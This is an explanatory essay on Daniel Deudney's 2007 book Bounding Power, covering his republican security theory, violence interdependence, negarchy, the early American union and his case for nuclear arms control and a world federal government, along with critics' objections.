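# Daniel Deudney's Bounding Power: republican security theory and destructive technology

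## The book, its question and its awards

*Bounding Power: Republican Security Theory from the Polis to the Global Village* is a work of international theory that the American political scientist Daniel Deudney published in 2007. It is about security-from-violence, the protection of people's bodies from violent harm by outsiders, fellow citizens or their own government. Deudney argues that people have this security only if they avoid both having no common government and having one that nobody can restrain. He adds that technology keeps enlarging the area over which they must avoid both. That area was roughly a city and its fields for the ancient Greeks (the "polis" of the subtitle) and, on his account, has been the whole planet since the invention of nuclear weapons.

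Deudney uses "republic" to mean a political association based on popular sovereignty and mutual limits on power, so "republican" here does not refer to the American party. He asks how large an area people must bring under a common government to be safe, and what kind of government can protect them without becoming a danger itself.

Deudney came to this question through policy work. According to Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney*, he handled energy and environment for Senator John Durkin of New Hampshire in the late 1970s, then became a senior researcher at the Worldwatch Institute, a small Washington think tank, where he wrote about renewable energy and space weapons. *Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 1983), written there, traces the military use of technology from ocean-going sail through the airplane to nuclear weapons. He left Washington for a doctorate at Princeton, where he wrote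 his dissertation on geopolitics, the study of how geography and technology interact with politics.

In a long interview with Theory Talks, *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney says that working on arms control in these years persuaded him that the nuclear problem came from the ideas about states and power that people automatically applied to it. His dissertation dealt with writers who tried to make political sense of the industrial revolution between 1890 and 1945, and he sided with H. G. Wells and the philosopher John Dewey against the realists and imperialists whom most readers associate with geopolitics. He calls Dewey's *The Public and its Problems* (1927) the most important book in twentieth-century political thought. Dewey argued that industry binds strangers together by exposing them to the same effects, so that they become a "public" with a shared problem and need a form of government that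 fits it. Someone working on nuclear policy could easily extend this argument to say that if a war between two countries can kill people in all the others, everyone on Earth belongs to one public, and no government fits it.

### Anarchy, hierarchy and the two schools

In international theory, anarchy means the absence of a common government over the actors in question, and it does not imply disorder as it does in ordinary speech. France and Brazil are in anarchy with each other, however friendly they are, because no authority above them both could settle a dispute and enforce the decision. The actors can also be individuals, as in the "state of nature" that Thomas Hobbes imagined in the seventeenth century, where nobody has a ruler and anyone might attack anyone else.

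Hierarchy is rule from above. Most governments involve some of it, and having a police force doesn't make a city a tyranny. Deudney worries about the extreme form, rule without effective restraint, because a ruler whom nobody can check may imprison or kill the people he was supposed to protect. Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for an order of mutual restraints that prevents both pure anarchy and pure hierarchy. He disagrees with the common picture of political orders as points on a line between these two extremes, where a step away from one is a step toward the other.

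Two schools dominate the study of how states behave, and Deudney assigns three leading ideas to each. Realism stresses anarchy, self-help and the balance of power. Anarchy means there is no world police, so each state has to provide for its own defence. Its weapons frighten its neighbours, who arm or form alliances in response. When one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others have a reason to combine against it. Realists therefore expect war to remain possible for as long as separate states exist. The best-known modern version is the neorealism of Kenneth Waltz, who built his theory on anarchy.

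In international theory, liberalism is the school that expects democracy, trade and international institutions to moderate conflict among states. Voters who would have to fight and pay for a war may refuse to support it, merchants lose money when their customers become enemies, and institutions give governments a regular way to make agreements and see whether others keep them. Many liberals accept the realists' starting point, that states live under anarchy, but think states can cooperate a good deal without replacing it.

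Deudney complains that realists write about violence but say little about how technology changes its reach, while liberals write about interdependence but mostly mean trade. In the Theory Talks interview, he says that hardly anyone studies violence interdependence, which is how far actors can do violent harm to one another. He admires Waltz for developing what Hobbes and Rousseau had written about anarchy, but thinks that Waltz left out "something really important". *Bounding Power* grew out of that doubt.

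### An older body of thought

Deudney argues that the main ideas of realism and liberalism are fragments of one older body of thought, which came mostly from people who lived in republics and wrote about how republics survive. Princeton University Press puts the claim strongly in its summary of the book, saying that realism and liberalism were "largely invented by republicans writing about republics." Deudney therefore disputes the origins that both schools claim. Realists often present their school as the accumulated wisdom of the West since the Greeks, while liberals usually trace theirs to Immanuel Kant and the economists of the nineteenth century.

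Realists claim Thucydides, Niccolò Machiavelli and Jean-Jacques Rousseau, but all three also wrote about democratic or republican politics. Thucydides, whom realists quote on how the strong treat the weak, was a general of democratic Athens, and his history of its war with Sparta describes what the long war did to Athenian politics. Machiavelli is famous for his advice to princes, but he served the republic of Florence and wrote a long commentary on the republic of Rome. Rousseau supplied realists with a parable about hunters who fail to cooperate because none can trust the others. He also signed his work as a citizen of Geneva, and his best-known political book is about how a people can govern itself.

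Hobbes is a hard case for the claim that republicans invented these ideas, because he defended absolute monarchy and blamed the reading of Greek and Roman authors for rebellion. Deudney draws on his reasoning about when life without a government becomes unbearable, which he thinks depended on physical circumstances that later realists stopped mentioning. In a review of *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Takashi Inoguchi (2008) describes Hobbes and John Locke as two heroes of the reconstruction, with Hobbes moving toward absolutism to escape anarchy and Locke looking for more freedom without the loss of law and order. Inoguchi praises Deudney for following these thinkers "as if they were engaged in a single, historic debate". That seems the most defensible version of the claim, since a monarchist can contribute a good argument to a debate with republicans. It is weaker than saying that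 republicans invented the ideas, and the publisher's summary allows for the difference only with the word "largely".

Even if Deudney's history is right, it doesn't by itself make his theory right, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. A realist could agree that anarchy and the balance of power began as parts of republican thought and reply that later scholars kept the good parts. The history still matters, because part of realism's appeal comes from its claim to distinguished ancestors such as Thucydides and Machiavelli, and without them realists have to rely more on their arguments. Deudney also disputes the old charge that people who hope to restrain power are idealists who don't understand danger. He argues that the republican writers thought about violence constantly and paid more attention than modern realists do to the physical conditions that make it more or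 less dangerous.

### The title and the plan of the book

The title *Bounding Power* is a pun. Power bounds in the sense that human capabilities have grown, at times by enormous leaps, as science produced new machines and weapons. Bounding power also means limiting it, which republics exist to do, especially with the power to use violence. Deudney uses the phrase in both senses in the Theory Talks interview. The two meanings are connected because limits that worked at one level of technology may fail at the next. For example, restraints on a city's magistrates do little to protect its people once an army can reach them from across the sea.

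The book has three parts. "Traditions and Theory" sets out republican security theory and compares it with realism, liberalism and other related theories. "From the Polis to Federal Union" runs from the Greek cities and Rome through Venice, Britain and the European system of states to the American union of 1787, which Deudney treats as the high point of the early history. "Toward the Global Village" covers the industrial and nuclear periods, and writers who thought that railways, aircraft and finally the atomic bomb had made the existing states too small or too dangerous to protect anyone. Deudney concludes that security now requires a world government of mutual restraints, which he distinguishes sharply from a world state.

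### What kind of evidence the book offers

Most of the evidence comes from rereading texts that one of the schools claims. Deudney looks for what each author wrote about geography, weapons and the restraint of rulers, and shows how the pieces fit into a larger argument. He was a debater at school, and says that he still works by looking for the strongest opposing position and trying to defeat and replace it. This habit suits the book because it makes the confrontation with realism clear, but it also means that much of the book's subject matter depends on realism.

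This method can show what Montesquieu believed about the size of republics, but not whether he was correct. Deudney concedes in the preface that he does not test the arguments systematically and that the story he tells is Western and centred on America. Testing them would take a large study that graded how easily people could harm one another in many places and periods, before looking at the results, and then compared how safe they were under anarchy, unchecked rulers and republics. Deudney chose the book's historical cases because republican thinkers lived in them or wrote about them, so republics that failed early and left no theorists are probably missing.

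The book's Western focus probably doesn't matter very much for its claim about the ancestry of realism and liberalism, since both, as universities teach them, are mostly Western schools whose origins are reasonably sought in Western books. It matters a lot for the claim about security, because Deudney means that to hold for human beings in general. Ancient China would be an obvious case to examine. Its warring states fought for centuries until one conquered the rest and founded an empire, and since Deudney's theory treats both anarchy and unchecked rule as dangerous, it ought to address whether people were safer afterwards. Inoguchi presses a version of this objection. He finds republican ideas in the histories of many non-Western countries and thinks Deudney plays this down, although he also notes that Deudney reinterprets the North African historian Ibn Khaldun. He is also unsure that the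 right answer to the dominance of realism is to make republicanism dominant instead. He would rather have an explanation of why people hold such different pictures of world order.

Deudney acknowledges another limit. No society has ever left anarchy on a global scale, and he says that the best of the inherited theory "leaves us unable to say much about" doing so. He also told Theory Talks that nobody has good grounds for saying how likely the use of nuclear weapons is or what would follow, yet every nuclear policy depends on some guess about both. This uncertainty weakens his own position as well as everyone else's.

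### The awards

The book shared two prizes. In 2008 it was co-winner of the Robert L. Jervis and Paul W. Schroeder Best Book Award, which the International History and Politics section of the American Political Science Association (APSA) gives each year. The section's own list, APSA's *Jervis-Schroeder Award Winners*, gives the other winner as Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics*, a study of nuclear choices in East Asia and the Middle East. Under the current criteria in APSA's *International History and Politics Section Award Recipients*, the prize goes to the best book on international history and politics from the calendar year before the meeting at which the section presents it.

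In 2010 *Bounding Power* was co-winner of the International Studies Association's Book of the Decade award, for books from 2000 to 2009. The award excluded edited volumes and was meant for a book that had already made a "broad impact" on international studies or looked the most likely to make one. Daniel Nexon, a scholar of international relations, quoted the association's announcement in Duck of Minerva's *ISA Book of the Decade* (2009). He pointed out that broad impact isn't the same as originality or broad scope, and said it seemed odd to pick the book of a decade that had barely ended when the association could wait until 2015 or 2020 and judge with hindsight. Nexon listed five contenders of his own and repeated five from another scholar, Daniel Drezner, but neither list included *Bounding Power*.

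Deudney shared the Book of the Decade award, though some biographies leave this out. One of the Global Governance Forum's two biographies calls him co-winner of both prizes, while the other lists only the Book of the Decade and doesn't mention a second winner. The other winner appears to have been *Triangulating Peace* (2001) by Bruce Russett and John Oneal, since the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bruce Martin Russett* lists the same prize for the same decade.

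The prizes are good evidence that scholars admired the book, but not that its theory is correct. They are better evidence of admiration than the praise on the publisher's page, where the first quotation comes from G. John Ikenberry, a frequent co-author of Deudney's. Russett and Oneal, with whom Deudney is paired, tested the three liberal ideas, democracy, trade and international organizations, against statistics on conflicts between pairs of states. Nobody has done the same for Deudney's theory in *Bounding Power*, which he bases on old books and a reading of history.

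## How technology enlarges the area that needs common government

Deudney's theory starts from the claim that people are insecure when nothing limits the violence that others can do to them. Inoguchi, reviewing the book for the Carnegie Council, explains that these limits may come from the material context, meaning the geography and technology within which people live, as when a mountain range separates two armies or nobody has advanced weapons. Otherwise people have to build them through politics. For example, two villages on opposite sides of a wide desert may be safe from each other without any agreement, because neither can get an armed party across alive. Once somebody invents the truck, the desert no longer protects them, and they need some other restraint to stay as safe as they were.

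The first half of the theory generalises this. Geography and technology determine the degree of violence interdependence among a group of actors, meaning how much harm they can do each other. They can live with anarchy unless this interdependence is intense. When it is, security requires "substantive government" over the whole area in which they can do each other that much harm. Deudney uses the term to mean more than cooperation among independent governments.

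### The four degrees and the two anarchies

In the Theory Talks interview, Deudney grades violence interdependence as absent, weak, strong or intense. He gives no threshold for any of them there, but his use of the words suggests roughly these meanings:

| Degree | What the actors can do to one another | Anarchy among them |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing, because they can't reach each other | Harmless |
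| Weak | Raid now and then, with great effort | Second anarchy: tolerable |
| Strong | Invade and conquer, but slowly enough for a defender to prepare | Second anarchy: dangerous but tolerable |
| Intense | Kill quickly, with little warning and no dependable defence | First anarchy: incompatible with security |

*Deudney* (2008), a blogger's notes on the book's first chapter, quotes the central definition: "situations of intense violence interdependence combined with anarchy are a first anarchy." Hobbes had already distinguished this from a milder kind of anarchy in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that nobody is safe without a government because even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help. He admitted that kings also live in anarchy, armed and watching one another, but thought this caused much less misery because their subjects could go on working behind the frontier.

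"First anarchy" and "second anarchy" describe how bad an anarchy is, whoever the actors are. In a review in *The Long View* that dates from 2007, Reilly (2020) uses the labels a little differently, with "first anarchy" for individuals who have no state and "second anarchy" for the states they form. This usage fits most of history. But if weapons improve until states can kill each other's people as easily as Hobbes's individuals could kill one another, Deudney would say the states are now in a first anarchy.

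### Reach, speed and destructive power

Violence interdependence depends on the reach of weapons as well as their destructive power. A hydrogen bomb that its owner could move only by ox cart would threaten neighbouring provinces but hardly matter overseas. Reilly argues that nuclear delivery systems are more intolerable than the bombs, and complains that Deudney misses this point. Deudney does address it in a later work, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024). There he describes nuclear forces as a combination of bombs, the rockets and aircraft that carry them, and the computers and satellites that guide them, and notes that the main agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt mostly with delivery systems.

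The danger also depends on who can start the violence and how long anyone has to stop it. Global Governance Forum's *Daniel Deudney on Humankind's Nuclear Predicament* (2023) summarises an interview in which Deudney compares the nuclear powers to people who have filled their own house with dynamite on short fuses and authorised someone to blow it up under some circumstances. The same dynamite would be much less dangerous with a week-long fuse.

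Deudney develops the variable further in *Pax Atomica*, a book project on geopolitics, arms control and limited government. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, announcing a seminar on it, lists its main ideas as violence, interdependence, accessibility and distinctiveness. Accessibility presumably means how many actors can get hold of a weapon, and distinctiveness how easily inspectors can tell the weapon and its ingredients from ordinary things. Accessibility would improve the theory because two weapons with the same range and power create very different dangers if nine governments can build one and any chemist can build the other. Distinctiveness would improve it because an authority that only has to watch one rare material can leave most of life alone, so people need less government. Nuclear weapons are distinctive in this sense. Deudney says that all the world's fissile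 uranium and plutonium, which every bomb requires, would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium, and that it gives off radiation that instruments can detect.

### One city through four periods

Florence shows how one place can pass through these situations as technology changes. In the thirteenth century its leading families fought each other from fortified towers a few streets apart. Violence interdependence inside the walls was intense, so Florentines needed a government over the city and the countryside that fed it. Siena, a rival republic, was a few days' march away. Its army crushed the Florentines at Montaperti in 1260, but Florence recovered and remained a republic, with interruptions, until the 1530s. The two cities were in a second anarchy, with strong interdependence that was frightening but didn't force them to share a government.

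By early modern times, larger armies with better guns could threaten Florence from much further away. Charles VIII of France led his army across the Alps at the start of September 1494 and entered the city about eleven weeks later. A single city was now too small to protect itself reliably, so on this theory it needed to belong to a larger state. Interdependence across Europe was strong at most, and the continent did not need one government because mountains, seas and slow transport gave other states time to form alliances against a conqueror.

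Reilly thinks this overstates the influence of geography. He observes that the Andes are as broken up as Greece, yet by the sixteenth century they contained one of the most centralised empires in history. He also thinks India's terrain favours a single ruler, but its history looks more like Europe's than like China's. These cases are stronger evidence against the idea that mountains predict where governments will form than against the claim about security, since an emperor may conquer far more land than his subjects' safety requires, and people may fail to build a government that they need. But if real governments can be much larger or smaller than security requires, the map of existing states is hardly evidence for the theory.

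Wells and Dewey wrote while railways, steamships and aircraft were breaking down old barriers. In *The War in the Air* (1908), Wells imagined airships bombing New York, and he argued for decades that Europe's states, whose borders dated from the age of horse travel, had become too small for their machines. Dewey's idea of a public leads to a similar conclusion. According to Reilly's account of the book, industry began to extend the reach of armies in the mid-nineteenth century, until the second anarchy threatened to become intolerable. In September 1943, Allied bombers crossed the sea in a few hours, attacked Florence's railway yards and killed about two hundred people. Interdependence within Europe was then between strong and intense, and if it was intense, Europeans needed a common government for at least the continent.

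Deudney has no doubt that nuclear missiles make interdependence intense across the whole planet, which therefore needs a common government. A ballistic missile can reach any place from any other in less than an hour, and mountains don't slow it down. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads, with a combined power equal to several tonnes of TNT for every person alive. Scientists worked out in the 1970s that a large nuclear war could damage the ozone layer, and in the 1980s that soot from burning cities could block sunlight, chill the interiors of the continents for years and ruin harvests. Modellers still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to do this, but if the effect is anywhere near as bad as Deudney believes, a war could starve people in countries that took no part in it.

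Deudney argues that a state can't solve this problem by adding to its own forces. He uses "mode of protection" to mean a recurring set of security practices and the political structure that supports it. In the mode he calls real-state, the practices are concentrating, mobilising and using violent power. He says in the Theory Talks interview that this works only where violence is scarce and slow. A sixteenth-century king who doubled his army had a better chance of keeping invaders out, but a president who doubles the number of missiles can't use them to stop an incoming warhead, and gives the other side a reason to keep its own missiles ready for launch.

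### Seven answers to the nuclear question

Deudney asks which political arrangements can preserve security in the nuclear age, and calls this "the nuclear-political question." He told Theory Talks that seven schools of thought have tried to answer it. Three dominated scholarly debate during the Cold War. War strategists want many nuclear weapons and plans for fighting with them. Deterrence statists think a state needs fewer. Arms controllers want rival states to limit their weapons by mutual agreement, which states had very rarely done before 1945.

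He adds four schools that this debate tended to leave out:

- Nuclear one-worlders, who flourished in the late 1940s and early 1950s, wanted a world government in the form of a state. The realist Hans Morgenthau agreed that people needed one, but thought it impossible until they felt the kind of loyalty to the world that they feel to nations.
- Populist anti-nuclearists accuse the machinery of the state of acting against the security interests of the global public.
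- Deep arms controllers, such as the writer Jonathan Schell, want to abolish nuclear weapons.
- Theorists of omniviolence study what happens if the weapons leak to groups that aren't states and that nobody can easily deter.

Deudney thinks that a combination of these four gives a better answer than the Cold War three, although he rejects the one-worlders' world state.

Omniviolence is the hardest case for deterrence, which works by threatening something the other side wants to keep, because a group without territory may offer no target for retaliation. Deudney's list of possible users includes cults, revolutionary movements, criminal gangs and people planning coups. When the Soviet Union collapsed, many people feared that its weapons and fissile material would escape state control, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed drew attention to the groups that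 might want them. No such group is known to have obtained a nuclear weapon, and producing the material takes a large industrial plant, so a group would probably have to steal or buy it. If that barrier failed, the number of actors who could destroy a city might rise from nine governments to hundreds of groups, some of them living inside the countries they wanted to attack. Life under existing governments would then resemble Hobbes's state of nature.

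### Whether fear can make nuclear anarchy tolerable

Many deterrence theorists agree with Deudney that nuclear weapons changed war completely, and they call the adoption of deterrence "the nuclear revolution". Deudney objects that deterrence is only a moderate reform, since it leaves separate states in charge. But the deterrence theorists disagree with him about whether intense violence interdependence makes anarchy intolerable. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, describes the view of Waltz and others that the fear of nuclear war solves the problem by itself.

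In 1914 several governments hoped to win quickly. No government can sensibly hope for that against an enemy whose submarines would survive a surprise attack and could destroy the attacker's cities the same day. Leaders don't need much wisdom to see this, and the lack of a defense against missiles hardly matters if nobody has a reason to launch one. This argument is especially awkward for Deudney because his own starting point allows for it. If a mountain range counts as a restraint supplied by the material context, a deterrence theorist can count the certainty of retaliation as another, which becomes stronger as weapons become more destructive.

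The record gives this view some support. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the two superpowers never fought a large war against each other in more than forty years of hostility. Waltz's boldest prediction was that a world full of nuclear-armed states would never see war. The 1999 war between India and Pakistan around Kargil counts against it, since both had the bomb, though they kept the war small. Craig, who favours a world state himself, adds that trying to change the system is also dangerous. The great powers' arsenals probably help to keep the present order stable, so trying to replace it might cause the war that the change was meant to prevent.

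Deudney replies that nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war well enough to depend on fear in this way. Decades without nuclear war are only weak evidence of how large the risk is. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 percent a year, there would be about a 44 percent chance of getting through the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 without one. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance would be about 92 percent. This record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Yet over the next century, a 1 percent annual risk means a 63 percent chance of nuclear war, while a 0.1 percent risk means about 10 percent.

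Deudney's 2024 chapter gives reasons to think that people used to underestimate the danger. Historians have learned that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 came much closer to nuclear use than most had believed, and that luck helped to end it safely. Accidents have involved both the weapons and the systems that control them, and leaders in a crisis reason less well than deterrence requires. This evidence is consistent with his claim that nobody knows how great the danger actually is.

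This is a good reply to anyone as confident as Waltz. But it doesn't show that nuclear anarchy is intolerable, because nobody can estimate the risks of replacing it either. Deudney needs a further premise, for example that people shouldn't accept an unknown chance of killing billions when they could work on an alternative. That premise is reasonable, but it is a judgement about which risks to take, and someone who feared world tyranny more than nuclear war could reject it.

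### Measuring "intense" before a catastrophe

The theory also risks being circular. If "intense" interdependence just means interdependence too high for people to be safe without a common government, then it is incompatible with safe anarchy by definition, whatever the facts about missiles. Deudney can avoid this by grading interdependence from physical facts alone, many of which can be established in peacetime. Engineers can measure range, flight time and explosive power, and test whether defences work. For example, no nuclear war was needed to establish that a missile can cross an ocean in under an hour.

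It is much harder to say where on these scales "strong" becomes "intense". The Second World War killed tens of millions of people, and bombers burned whole cities in a night, which sounds intense. But the war lasted six years, defenders shot down many of the bombers, and most of the states that fought still exist, which sounds more like the top of "strong". A theorist who picks the label after seeing how many people died hasn't explained the deaths. "Tolerable" has a similar problem. Thucydides reports that the Athenians killed the men of Melos and enslaved its women and children, and the Melians could hardly have called that anarchy tolerable. Deudney must mean that most people in a second anarchy can live through it most of the time, but this leaves open how many massacres like the one at Melos would make it intolerable.

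"Incompatible with security" can also mean two things. One is that people are exposed to sudden death at the hands of others, whether or not anyone attacks. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, seems to have this sense in mind when he calls nuclear war an "objective existential threat". Everyone within range of a missile is insecure in this sense, but a deterrence theorist can agree and ask why exposure matters if the attack never comes.

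Alternatively, it may mean that the attack will come. Craig writes that anarchy and nuclear arsenals together portend "an eventual nuclear war", at least if anarchy is defined, as it usually is, as a condition in which major war is possible. This is a prediction, but "eventual" sets no date, so no number of peaceful years could refute it. To test it, one would have to name a rate, such as at least one nuclear war every two centuries among states that have missiles and no common government. Eighty-one years without one would be some evidence against that rate, but far from enough to rule it out.

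## How a common government can be kept from becoming a despotism

If Deudney is right that nuclear weapons have made a common government necessary for the whole planet, people would also need protection from that government. Governments have killed their own subjects on the scale of wars. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people, more than twice the number of Americans who died in combat in the Second World War. The Khmer Rouge killed at least a fifth of all Cambodians in under four years, through executions, forced labour and hunger. Craig explains that Deudney counts "death by state" alongside war as a threat to human survival, and rejects a world state for that reason. A tyrannical world state would also be harder to escape than any tyranny so far. Some Cambodians fled to Thailand, and the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, but the subjects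 of a world tyranny would have no border to cross and no foreign army to free them.

Deudney cites Locke against Hobbes's case for an absolute ruler in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), an article on the early American union. Locke argued that a man is much worse off under the arbitrary power of someone who commands 100,000 men than he would be facing 100,000 separate men. Separate men are mostly busy with their own affairs and may fight one another, while a commander can send them all after the same victim.

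### Negarchy and the triangle

Deudney calls an order of mutual restraints a "negarchy", from "negation". He cites the American politician John C. Calhoun, who distinguished the positive power to act from the negative power to prevent or stop an action, and thought a constitutional government needed both. A parliament that can refuse to pay for an army and a court that can free a prisoner both have negative power. Two states that inspect each other's missile bases also restrain each other, without either ruling the other.

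Deudney told Theory Talks that he prefers to place political orders on a triangle, with anarchy, hierarchy and negarchy at its corners, rather than on the usual line from anarchy to hierarchy. On the line, a federation looks like an unfinished state. The triangle also allows for changes that don't fit on the line. When Parliament limited the English crown in 1689, it moved England away from hierarchy without making violence among the English more likely. The United States and the Soviet Union moved slightly away from anarchy when they signed arms treaties, though neither gained authority over the other.

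Deudney treats negarchy as a separate principle, though it could be seen as only a mixture of anarchy and hierarchy. Inoguchi comes close to this second view in his review of *Bounding Power*, where he describes Deudney's republicanism as combining different degrees of anarchy and hierarchy at different levels of political life. Real republics do contain hierarchy, in their prisons for example. But a mixture can leave people exposed to the dangers of both, as when a warlord robs the villagers he rules and can't keep out the warlord next door. People's safety depends less on how much rule there is than on whether those with weapons can stop one another, which a scale from anarchy to hierarchy doesn't measure.

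### Why republics stayed small

Republican writers knew a good deal about restraining rulers in small places, but size posed a dilemma, which Montesquieu stated in 1748: foreign armies destroy small republics, and large ones decay from within. Reilly describes Deudney's version as two "Iron Laws". Wealth from trade made citizens worse soldiers, so the republics that survived tended to be small and poor, in isolated valleys or on islands. Republics that expanded needed strong executives, who turned into monarchs and then despots.

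Rome was the standard example. Its early soldiers were farmers who went home after the campaign. Later wars in Spain, Africa and Asia lasted for years, and soldiers came to depend on their generals for plunder and for land when they retired. Sulla marched such an army into Rome in 88 BC, Caesar began another civil war in 49 BC, and by 27 BC Augustus was ruling as an emperor. The Senate still met, but no army would obey it against him.

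Venice, the Netherlands and England partly escaped the dilemma because they relied on navies. A fleet can protect trade and stop an invasion, but an admiral can't easily use it to seize control of inland towns.

Montesquieu suggested that small republics could also form a confederation for their common defense while each kept its own government. Alexander Hamilton adopted this idea in the Federalist Papers, the essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the American constitution. Hamilton warned that if the thirteen states stayed separate, they would come to fear one another as European states did. Each would then keep a permanent army and strengthen the executive that commanded it, and frightened citizens would accept the loss of freedom. A union would protect liberty inside the states by removing their reason to arm against each other. It could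 also be much larger than a Greek city, because citizens who elect representatives don't have to meet in one place to govern.

### How the American union worked

Deudney calls the American order from 1787 to 1861 the Philadelphian system, after the city where delegates wrote the constitution. He argues that it was neither a state nor a system of separate states. The union lacked a monopoly of legitimate violence, which a state must have under the definition scholars usually take from the sociologist Max Weber. But its members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries.

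Most of the armed men were in state militias, which in principle included nearly all able-bodied white men. The states chose the militia officers. The federal army had fewer than a thousand soldiers in 1789 and only about 16,000 in 1860, when the country had 31 million people. Madison estimated in Federalist 46 that the country could support a federal army of 25,000 or 30,000 at most, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen if it attacked the states.

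Congress could call out the militia to enforce federal law, put down a rebellion or repel an invasion. In 1794 President Washington assembled about 13,000 militiamen from four states against farmers in western Pennsylvania who were resisting a tax on whiskey. He could do this because the states cooperated. In 1812 the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut opposed the war with Britain and refused to supply militia for it, and the federal government could do little about it.

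The founders divided power within the federal government too. Only Congress could declare war, and it couldn't fund the army for more than two years at a time. The president commanded the forces but couldn't raise them. According to *The Philadelphian system*, the delegates considered copying Rome's two consuls, who shared command. They remembered that Hannibal had destroyed a Roman army under two consuls at Cannae, and settled on one commander-in-chief. Each state legislature chose two senators, whatever the state's population, so the states could obstruct federal laws from inside Congress.

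In return, the states agreed not to make treaties, keep regular troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, or go to war unless they faced invasion. The Supreme Court heard their disputes with one another, and a state that attacked its neighbour risked war with the rest of the union. Recent events had made these limits easier to accept. Settlers from Connecticut had fought Pennsylvanians over the Wyoming Valley, and many Massachusetts militiamen had refused to put down an uprising of indebted farmers in 1786.

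### Why the union broke

The system came to depend on the slave states and the free states being able to block each other. Congress kept their numbers equal in the Senate by admitting new states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri in 1820 and 1821. But California entered as a free state in 1850 without a matching slave state, and Minnesota and Oregon followed in 1858 and 1859. Deudney argues that after these two admissions the South's position seemed beyond recovery unless the country expanded into the Caribbean. Meanwhile, settlers were killing each other over whether Kansas would allow slavery. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without a single electoral vote from a slave state. Seven states left the union before he took office, and four more left after the war began.

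The Civil War killed roughly 700,000 soldiers. Afterwards Americans stopped treating "the United States" as a plural noun, which Deudney cites as a sign that the loose union had become a nation. He blames slavery and the struggle over new territory for the collapse, but the union's design also contributed. The states had their own governments, officers and armed citizens so that they could resist a federal tyrant, and eleven of them used these to fight a civil war. It's hard to see how a union could give its members the means to resist the centre and ensure that they used them only for good reasons. The system lasted about as long as one human life, which is a respectable span for a constitution. But if a world union with nuclear-armed members ended the same way, the war could kill most of the people in it.

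### Nuclear arms control as mutual restraint

Deudney therefore proposes demobilising nuclear weapons rather than leaving them with the members, as the founders left muskets with the militias. He argues that the real-state mode of protection, which concentrates and mobilises violence, is useless against missiles. His alternative is a republican federal mode, made up of practices that demobilise violence and slow it down. Militias partly worked this way because farmers take time to assemble. Governments could take the warheads off their missiles, store them where foreign inspectors can watch them, and eventually dismantle them. A leader who decided on war might then have to wait a month to start it, which would give other people time to stop him.

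Deudney's 2024 chapter places these measures on a continuum from "shallow" to "deep" arms control, all aimed at "lengthening the fuse." A shallow treaty might limit the number of missiles. At the deep end, governments would have no assembled weapons but would still know how to build them. Jonathan Schell thought this knowledge would go on deterring everyone, because a government that secretly built ten bombs would soon face rivals with bombs of their own. This deterrence works only if inspectors discover the cheating before the cheater can gain anything by it. In a bad crisis, when a long fuse is most needed, each side might also shorten it by racing to rearm for fear that the other had already begun.

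Deudney's final goal goes beyond treaties, because governments can leave them. He wants what the book calls a "fully nonhierarchical, fully republican, world federal government" (quoted in Craig). It would be a government because it would bind even the great powers, but not a world state, because no central authority would have a monopoly of arms. Deudney argues that a world government wouldn't need such a monopoly. States built central armies and strong executives largely to deal with foreign enemies, and a government of the whole planet wouldn't have any.

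He also relies on what he calls "recessed deterrence and unconquerability". Members could rebuild their weapons if one of them cheated, and nobody could profitably occupy a country whose people were determined to resist. Reilly replies that a region nobody can conquer is also one that nobody can govern. This overlooks government by consent, since Switzerland would be very hard to conquer but its people still accept its laws and taxes. Consent doesn't help with a cult that is building a bomb, however, so somebody has to be able to stop it by force. Police could do this without a world army, provided that the local government let them in.

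Deudney takes some encouragement from the history of arms control. The American and Soviet governments agreed to limit their missiles, and each let the other's inspectors watch it destroy a whole class of them. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Since about 2000, however, much of this arms control has ended. The United States withdrew from several of the main treaties, and New START, the last treaty that limited the two largest arsenals, expired in February 2026. Deudney blames governments for abandoning measures that had worked. He is probably right, but a sceptic would expect governments to abandon restraints that they can drop whenever they like.

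### Who would join, and how

Charles Kupchan, reviewing *Bounding Power* in 2007, ranked it among the most important recent works of international theory and praised how it joined that field to "the logic of republican politics". Michael Boyle, whom Princeton University Press quotes, expected it to become a landmark. Even readers who admire the argument, though, may doubt that anyone could build what Deudney describes.

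Craig doubts that the great powers would agree to it. He looks back to 1946, when American officials proposed that an international agency take control of atomic weapons and regulate atomic energy. Their plan had a negarchical feature, since the agency would have spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its own soil would have left its rivals with plants of their own. But the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors, mostly from the West, while the United States still had its bombs. American leaders feared Soviet cheating, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a "99% guarantee" against it was not enough. The version that went to the United Nations allowed no veto over the punishment of violators, and the Soviet government wouldn't support it.

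Craig concludes that governments will disarm only if some authority can guarantee that everyone else has disarmed, and that only an authority with a monopoly of war-making weapons can guarantee this. He thinks Deudney's looser union would amount to a Pax Americana, which illiberal nuclear powers would refuse to join. But such powers would be a problem for Craig's own world state too, since Stalin wouldn't let in inspectors and would hardly have accepted a world army. Deudney seems not to have published a reply to Craig.

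Inoguchi complains that Deudney doesn't explain how people would reach a world government without the violence and rigid hierarchy he wants to avoid. Inoguchi wonders whether the United States would have to behave like Elizabeth I, who in his account established absolutism by weakening England's medieval powers. Craig recalls in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that Bertrand Russell once went much further, arguing that since total disarmament wasn't going to happen, the only way to get a world government was to wage war on the Soviet Union.

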